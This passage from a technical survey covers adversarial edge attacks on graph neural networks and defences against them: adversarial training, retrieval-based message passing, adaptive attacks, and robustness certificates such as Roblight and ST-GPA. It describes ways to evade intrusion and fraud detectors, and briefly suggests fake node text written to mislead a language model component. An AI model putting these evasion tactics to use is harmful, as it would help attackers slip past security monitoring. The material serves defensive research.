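*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* considers an attacker who hides malicious traffic by opening extra benign connections. It protects the detector with adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data.

The detector trains on the original traffic for 100 rounds. For the next 100, the defender copies some benign connections and moves both ends of each copy to computers with very few connections. Each copy keeps its original traffic statistics, such as duration and size. The number of copies rises every 20 rounds to avoid overwhelming the detector at the start.

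The network learns weights that still work when a neighbourhood contains extra benign edges, but this does not prevent dilution. In the linearised GCN, the old neighbours would lose exactly as much weight as before, because training changes the numbers $z_j$ but not the influences.

The tests used two public collections of network traffic, with a separate detector for each of 13 kinds of malicious activity. In the best case, the Menti botnet, the ordinary detector found an average of 2.7% of the malicious traffic under attacks that used benign connections, while the hardened detector found 92.6%. The gains varied between threats, and no hardened detector found all the malicious traffic.

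Performance without an attack barely changed. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on one collection and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other. A slightly larger share of alarms were false, which could matter on a busy network where most traffic is benign.

The training examples closely resemble the test attack because both add benign edges to more or less random computers. The paper warns that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks like this one. An attacker who chose edges for their effect on the detector would be a harder test.

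Mujkanovic and colleagues also point out that adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from. If the attacker has already poisoned the graph, the defender trains the network to give the same answers on variations of the poisoned graph, which could reinforce the attack.

### Retrieving a fixed number of nodes

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RTA, a method for graphs whose nodes have text, such as product descriptions. RTA, which does not average over all of a node's neighbours, works in three steps.

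1. A language model turns each node's text into a list of numbers. Its prompt also includes the texts of three neighbours and any training labels they have, with an instruction to discount neighbours that contradict the node's own text.
2. RTA ranks all other nodes by combining text similarity with closeness in the graph, in equal parts, and picks the top five.
3. It averages these five, along with their training labels, adds the node's own representation and passes the result to an ordinary neural network.

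In the third step, each of the five retrieved nodes contributes a fifth of the average, however many edges the target has. Added edges can't gradually shrink a node's weight, but they can push it out of the top five. RTA measures closeness by a random walk that often returns to its start, and rescales the scores so that the closest node scores 1. New edges at $t$ make the walk visit $a$, $b$ and $c$ less often, but the rescaling cancels this decrease.

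In the running example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have a closeness of 1, and each new neighbour has a closeness of 0.93 whether the attacker adds four or nine. If the texts of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are also more similar to the target's, all three stay in the top five, so new neighbours can fill at most two of those places.

The first step is less protected. After the attacker adds nine edges, the target has twelve neighbours. If RTA draws three of them at random for the prompt, there is a 38% chance that the attacker added the edges to all three. In that case, the target's own representation depends on how well the language model follows the instruction to discount them.

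Li, Chen and colleagues used four graphs of Amazon products to test RTA against SGA, the attack that searches only near its target. SGA changed the edges after training. The first column is for a neural network that uses only each node's own text.

| Graph | Text only, clean | GCN, clean | RTA, clean | RTA under SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 51.2% | 56.3% | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| History | 82.0% | 84.4% | 87.0% | 79.3% |
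| Photo | 60.7% | 84.0% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Computers | 65.3% | 87.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% |

RTA lost 5 to 8 points and remained well ahead of the GCN, the GAT and the median network under the same attack. It was also more accurate than the GCN on clean data for all ten graphs in the paper, though it needs text and a language model. But on History, the text-only network's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 79.3% for RTA under attack. Changes to the edges can't affect the text-only network, so a defender who expected such attacks on History would have done better to ignore the graph.

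### Capping recent edges and keeping a feature-only prediction

Two simpler measures can be inferred from the formula, but none of the papers discussed here tests either one as a defence against added edges.

A platform that knows when each edge appeared could limit the total weight of recent edges at every node, for example to 20%. In the running example under mean normalisation, the old neighbours and the target itself would then keep at least 80% of the weight at $t$. The unobserved share could not fall below $0.8 \cdot 0.45 = 0.36$, which is its value after one added edge without the limit. If the unseen nodes average zero, the lead would stay at or above 0.16 even if every new neighbour passed on −1.

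The cap would also delay the network's response to genuine changes, such as when someone joins a new workplace and most of their relevant contacts are recent. An attacker could wait until the added edges no longer count as recent. New accounts have no old edges, so the network would classify them mainly by their own profiles, which a fraudster controls.

The other measure is to train a second network on features alone and combine its prediction with the GCN's. Suppose the feature-only network gives $t$ a lead of +1, and its prediction has a weight of 0.3 against the GCN's 0.7. After nine added edges, the GCN's lead is −0.307 in the worst case for the defender, but the combined lead is $0.3 - 0.7 \cdot 0.307 = 0.085$, so the prediction stays correct.

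How much this would reduce accuracy depends on the data. In the table above, ignoring the graph lowers accuracy by 2 points on History and by more than 20 on Photo and Computers. Combining the two predictions should reduce accuracy less than using features alone. A defender could also leave the GCN's prediction unchanged and investigate only the nodes where the two networks disagree, though many of these would probably be genuine. Neither version would help against a fake account with a convincing profile, because the features themselves would be misleading.

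### Attacks designed for the defence

The results so far come from attacks designed without considering the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined how much this matters. They surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by approach and chose seven before running any experiments. These include GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and a softened median that also spreads information beyond immediate neighbours, but not the plain median or the trimmed mean.

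They designed an adaptive attack for each defence, with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. They began with simple methods, such as trying every possible edge at the target or its neighbours, then moved on to gradient-based attacks. Where a defence blocked the gradients, they replaced or removed the responsible part during the search, then tested the resulting edges on the complete defence. They also optimised the margin instead of the training loss, and tuned the attacks' settings.

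Mujkanovic and colleagues got past GCN-Jaccard by restricting Nettack to edges that the filter would keep, and had a first working attack in about half an hour. They needed three days for a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix to its main patterns, which they broke with edges that fit those patterns, often links to well-connected nodes. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and the softened median, so an attack that can only add edges would miss part of their weakness.

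They tested the defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer against attacks made before and after training, both on single nodes and on the whole graph. They tuned each defence to resist the adaptive attacks as well as it could without losing clean accuracy. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only accuracy above that of a feature-only network, since below that level a defender would do better to discard the graph.

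Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. The softened median and GRAND, a method that randomly hides features during training, kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. The defence based on main patterns did worst: its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after attacks changed 2% of the edges.

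These attackers knew far more than an attacker with a partial view would, so the 40% does not estimate how much such an attacker would gain by adapting. That gain probably varies a lot between defences. To avoid the GCN-Jaccard filter, an attacker needs only the features of the two nodes an edge would join, but to evade GNNGuard in the second layer, it needs their hidden representations, which depend on nodes it may not be able to see.

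None of the papers on KCES, the intrusion detector and RTA describes an adaptive attack on its own defence. Jia and colleagues tested KCES against standard attacks that do not take its score into account. The intrusion detector was tested against an attacker who knew almost nothing about it and connected at random. RTA was tested against SGA, which was designed for GCNs and does not target RTA's retrieval step or language model.

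Each of these defences could probably be tested with an adaptive attack. An attacker who sees the whole graph could compute KCES scores, since they do not depend on trained weights, and add only edges that score low. To test the detector, the attacker could connect to busy computers, unlike the quiet ones in the training examples. To test RTA, the attacker could add neighbours whose texts resemble the target's, or fake nodes with text written to mislead the language model. Until someone tries such attacks, the accuracies reported for these defences are best read as upper limits.

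## Proving that no small set of added edges can change a prediction

Every accuracy figure in the previous section depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A robustness certificate avoids this dependence. It is a proof that, within a given budget, no allowed change of edges alters the class that a network gives to a particular node. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts for $t$ in the original graph, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all graphs that an attacker could produce with at most $\Delta$ allowed changes. The certificate guarantees that

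$$s_y(G') > s_c(G') \quad \text{for every class } c \neq y \text{ and every graph } G' \in \mathcal{B}$$

A certificate protects whatever class the network predicts, even if that class is wrong. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predicted class is both correct and certified.

### Why the attacker's view does not matter

A certificate still holds when the attacker sees only part of the graph, because the condition covers every graph in $\mathcal{B}$, however the attacker arrived at it. Such an attacker may choose less damaging edges than one who sees everything, but any choice within the budget still produces a graph in $\mathcal{B}$, even if it includes edges to nodes for which the attacker knows only the identifier.

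A certificate must cover every small set of added edges, which can make it stricter than the real threat requires. If one edge out of thousands would change the prediction, the node gets no certificate, even though an attacker who cannot see the whole neighbourhood might never find that edge. The defender still cannot safely ignore the edge, because the attacker could add it by luck.

Limited access is easier to account for than limited knowledge. If a platform knows that some users cannot receive requests from strangers, it can leave edges between those users and strangers out of $\mathcal{B}$ and still have a proof.

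### A certificate for the running example

The defender can normally see the whole graph, including the nine outer nodes that the attacker cannot see. Suppose again that $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have $z = +1$, and that the attacker links $t$ to nodes with $z = -1$ whose other neighbours also have $z = -1$. The table shows how many such edges the attacker can add without changing the predicted class under mean normalisation.

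| Nine outer nodes | New neighbours have one further neighbour each | Three each | Seven each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All +1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The first column follows from the earlier calculation. A budget of one edge already fails if the outer nodes are all −1, but the eighth edge only gives a tie if they are all +1.

Seven applies to only one kind of edge, so it is not a certified budget. If the graph also contains nodes at −1 with seven further neighbours at −1, four edges can change the class. A certificate must cover these edges, edges at $a$, $b$ and $c$, and every mixture of them. In the bottom row, the true limit is three. As long as every $z_j$ is at least −1, no three changes can bring the lead below 0.02, even if some of them are deletions.

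The top row shows how a certificate can be stricter than the threat requires. The node has no certificate against even one added edge, but an attacker who cannot see the outer nodes needs nine edges of the first kind to be certain of changing the prediction. If each outer node were equally likely to be +1 or −1, all nine would be −1 in only one case out of 512, so few attackers would expect a single edge to work.

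### Checking every case with Roblight

If an attacker can add only one edge, a defender can try every possible edge. Chen and colleagues did this for edges at the node itself, and found that none could change the predicted class of about 20% of nodes in Cora and 15% in Citeseer. One added edge can change the class of the remaining nodes, so no method could certify a larger share of that GCN's nodes against such an attack.

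Larger budgets make this approach impractical. A node in Cora could gain roughly 2,700 edges, and there are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose five of them. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete, even for some small, fixed networks that use sums or means, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

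Earlier exact tools translate the question into a set of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Lu and colleagues' tool, Roblight, uses faster tests that sometimes give no answer, and splits the problem into smaller cases when that happens. It works as follows:

1. Mark every edge that the attacker may add or delete as undecided.
2. Return all undecided edges to their original state and run the network. If the class is wrong, Roblight has found an attack.
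3. Otherwise, calculate a range for each node's features, layer by layer, that covers every way of settling the undecided edges. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every rival, this case contains no attack.
4. If neither test gives an answer, pick one undecided edge and consider two cases, one where it keeps its original state and one where it changes, which uses up one unit of the budget. Repeat from step 2 for each.

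The paper prints the condition in step 3 with the classes swapped, but the argument only works with the classes in the order given here. The paper also counts a tie as robust, so the prediction in the example would still count as robust after the eighth edge is added.

The ranges in step 3 can be too wide, because they may combine values that no single graph produces. Accounting for the attacker's budget can narrow them. In the running example, $t$ averages over four values of +1. If the attacker could add any number of neighbours at −1, the average could fall almost to −1, but with three additions it cannot fall below 1/7. In the tests, this changed the running time little.

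Roblight gains more speed by starting with the edges closest to the target and recalculating only the nodes that a change can affect. On Cora problems that every version could solve, the version for mean aggregation averaged 0.001 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds without any of its optimisations.

Lu and colleagues tested networks with four layers and 32 hidden features per node. Each layer multiplies a node's own features by one matrix and the sum, maximum or mean of its neighbours' features by another. A GCN with mean normalisation essentially fits this design if the first matrix is zero and every node has a permanent edge to itself. A GCN with symmetric normalisation does not, because each neighbour's weight also depends on that neighbour's degree.

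The node tests covered Cora, Citeseer and three small graphs with little homophily, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 changes and a limit of 300 seconds per case. For mean aggregation, Roblight solved all 10,832 cases on Cora in an average of 0.11 seconds each. GNNev, an earlier tool that uses the commercial solver Gurobi, solved 7,473 of them in an average of 24 seconds each. On Citeseer, Roblight solved 13,234 of 13,248 cases and GNNev solved 11,708.

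These tests allowed only deletions. The next table shows the share of nodes that Roblight certified for mean aggregation.

| Deletions allowed | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 54% | 74% |
| 10 | 53% | 73% |

The shares level off because many nodes have few edges to delete. Lu and colleagues treat the edges as directed and let information flow only along incoming ones. A node has an average of 2.0 incoming edges in Cora and 1.4 in Citeseer. On Cora, 1,422 of the 2,708 nodes kept their class no matter which edges the attacker deleted. These certificates do not cover added edges, which were far more effective than deleted ones in Chen and colleagues' search.

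Roblight can handle additions, but Lu and colleagues tested them only on small graphs and on a different task, classifying whole graphs. For mean aggregation and budgets of up to five changes, Roblight solved 1,094 of 1,128 cases on MUTAG, where graphs have about 18 nodes, and 3,487 of 3,600 on ENZYMES, where they have about 33. It certified only 20% of the solved cases on MUTAG and 8% on ENZYMES. These rates are lower than those for deletions, probably in part because of the additions, although the task and the data also differ.

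Lu and colleagues know of no tool that reports exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden features per node. They do not report how long Roblight takes to certify a node in a graph like Cora against added edges, which is the case that matters for dilution.

### Certifying an ensemble against poisoning

Roblight's certificates assume that the trained weights stay fixed, so they do not apply if the owner retrains the network on the altered graph. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, replace the single network with many networks that vote, and limit how many votes each edge can affect. Their method, ST-GPA, therefore does not need to predict how an attack would affect training.

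ST-GPA divides the edges into $k$ groups. A fixed formula assigns each edge to a group using only the features of the two nodes it joins, so adding an edge never changes which group another edge is in. ST-GPA then trains a separate network for each group, using all the nodes, features and training labels but only that group's edges. Each network votes for a class, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

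An added or deleted edge changes one group and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the prediction for a node cannot change as long as the number of edge changes is at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - \max_{c \neq y}\,(n_c + \tau_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

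Here $\tau_c$ is 1 if a tie between $y$ and $c$ would go to $c$, and 0 otherwise. With 500 votes for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, the prediction is safe from up to 150 changes, or 149 if the runner-up would win a tie. To resist the nine edges in the running example, the winner needs a lead of 18 votes, or 19 if the runner-up would win a tie.

This argument does not depend on where the edges are, how much influence they have or what the attacker can see. It also holds for edges added after training, as long as the owner assigns them to groups in the same way. But the features must be genuine, and training on the same data must always give the same votes. The training labels must also be correct, unless the owner divides them into groups too, which ST-GPA can do.

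The certificate does not cover accounts that the attacker creates, which is a serious gap for a social network. Every network takes every node's features as input, so a fake node could affect many votes at once.

More groups allow larger certified budgets, since $r$ cannot exceed half of $k$, but they leave each network with fewer edges. Gosch and colleagues use 800 groups for Cora-ML, so each network has about ten of the 7,981 edges to connect 2,810 nodes. With more than about 30 groups and no further help, the voting networks were less accurate than a network using features alone.

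ST-GPA therefore creates new edges. Each network first predicts the nodes' classes, then links the pairs of nodes it is most confident share a class. This can add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had. A second network is trained on the resulting graph, and its prediction counts as the vote. Dilution helps the defender here because, as Gosch and colleagues explain, the extra edges weaken the effect of misleading ones.

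With this step, accuracy before any attack was about 76% in a comparison that appears to use Cora-ML. If it does, the certificate protects an advantage of only about two percentage points over a feature-only network, which reached 74.0% on that graph, while an ordinary GCN reached 78.8%. The possible advantage from using edges is larger on Pubmed, where the GCN reached 83.7% and the feature-only network 73.1%.

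Gosch and colleagues report certified accuracy against edge changes only as curves. The numbers they give are for wrong labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels changed and 36.2% with 10% changed. The 66.5% result varied by about 18 points between runs.

Gosch and colleagues do not know how close the certified budgets are to the real limits. The real limits may be much higher, because the proof assumes that every changed edge turns a vote in the most harmful direction. An attack designed for a single GCN hardly affected the ensemble, but it was not adaptive, and they leave designing an adaptive attack to future work.

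The method also needs homophily, because it links nodes that seem to share a class. On artificial graphs, the certificates became useful when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and were strong above 70%. Running time is another limit. Creating as many new edges as the graph already had, and training on them, took 1.9 seconds per group on Cora-ML and 67.8 seconds on ogbn-arxiv. On one machine, 800 groups would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on ogbn-arxiv, and ST-GPA usually adds far more edges. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet scale to graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv.

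### Bounds on the average case

A third approach limits how often a network's output changes, without checking individual nodes. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, define a network's vulnerability as the probability that a randomly chosen change within a budget $\epsilon$ shifts its output by more than $\sigma$. For changes to the edges of an $L$-layer GCN with symmetric normalisation, they prove that this probability is at most

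$$\gamma = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|X\|\,P\,(1 + LP)$$

Here $\|X\|$ is the norm of the feature matrix $X$, the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector, and $P$ is the product of the norms of the weight matrices.

The bound is too loose to be useful for a single target. In a two-layer network with $P = 1$ and features with a norm of at least 1, adding one edge corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 1, so $\gamma$ is at least $3/\sigma$. One node's class probabilities can shift by a distance of at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so the threshold $\sigma$ must be lower than that to detect a change at one node. This puts $\gamma$ above 2, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. Larger graphs usually make the bound looser because $\|X\|$ tends to grow with the number of nodes.

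The bound for edge changes is also the same whether the edge is at the target or too far away to affect it. Abbahaddou and colleagues' separate bound for feature changes does depend on the graph's structure. It sums the weights of all walks of $L-1$ steps, using a normalisation similar to the one that determines influence, and is usually lower for sparse graphs.

A low average does not in itself rule out one harmful edge, although Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that their definition also covers the worst case. If exactly one of 2,480 possible edges changed the target's class, a random choice would succeed only 0.04% of the time, but an attacker who could see the graph would find that edge.

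Keeping the weight norms small, as the formula suggests, does not necessarily protect the predicted class. Halving the weights of a linearised network lowers $\gamma$ and halves every score, but the order of the classes stays the same, so exactly the same edges change the prediction.

Abbahaddou and colleagues use their bounds to derive a defence called GCORN, which keeps the norm of each weight matrix near 1 by keeping the matrix close to one that preserves lengths. They tested it on four citation graphs against three standard attacks that could change up to 10% of the edges, and it was the most accurate method in 8 of the 12 settings. Under Metattack, its accuracy on Cora was 77.3%, compared with 73.0% for a GCN, but on Pubmed it was 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for GNNGuard. These accuracies were measured under particular attacks and are not certified to hold under others.

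*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) returns to the link between robustness and weight matrices and adds a defence called RobustCRF. It adjusts a trained network's predictions without retraining it, on the assumption that similar graphs should get similar predictions. That assumption does not prove that a particular node will keep its class.
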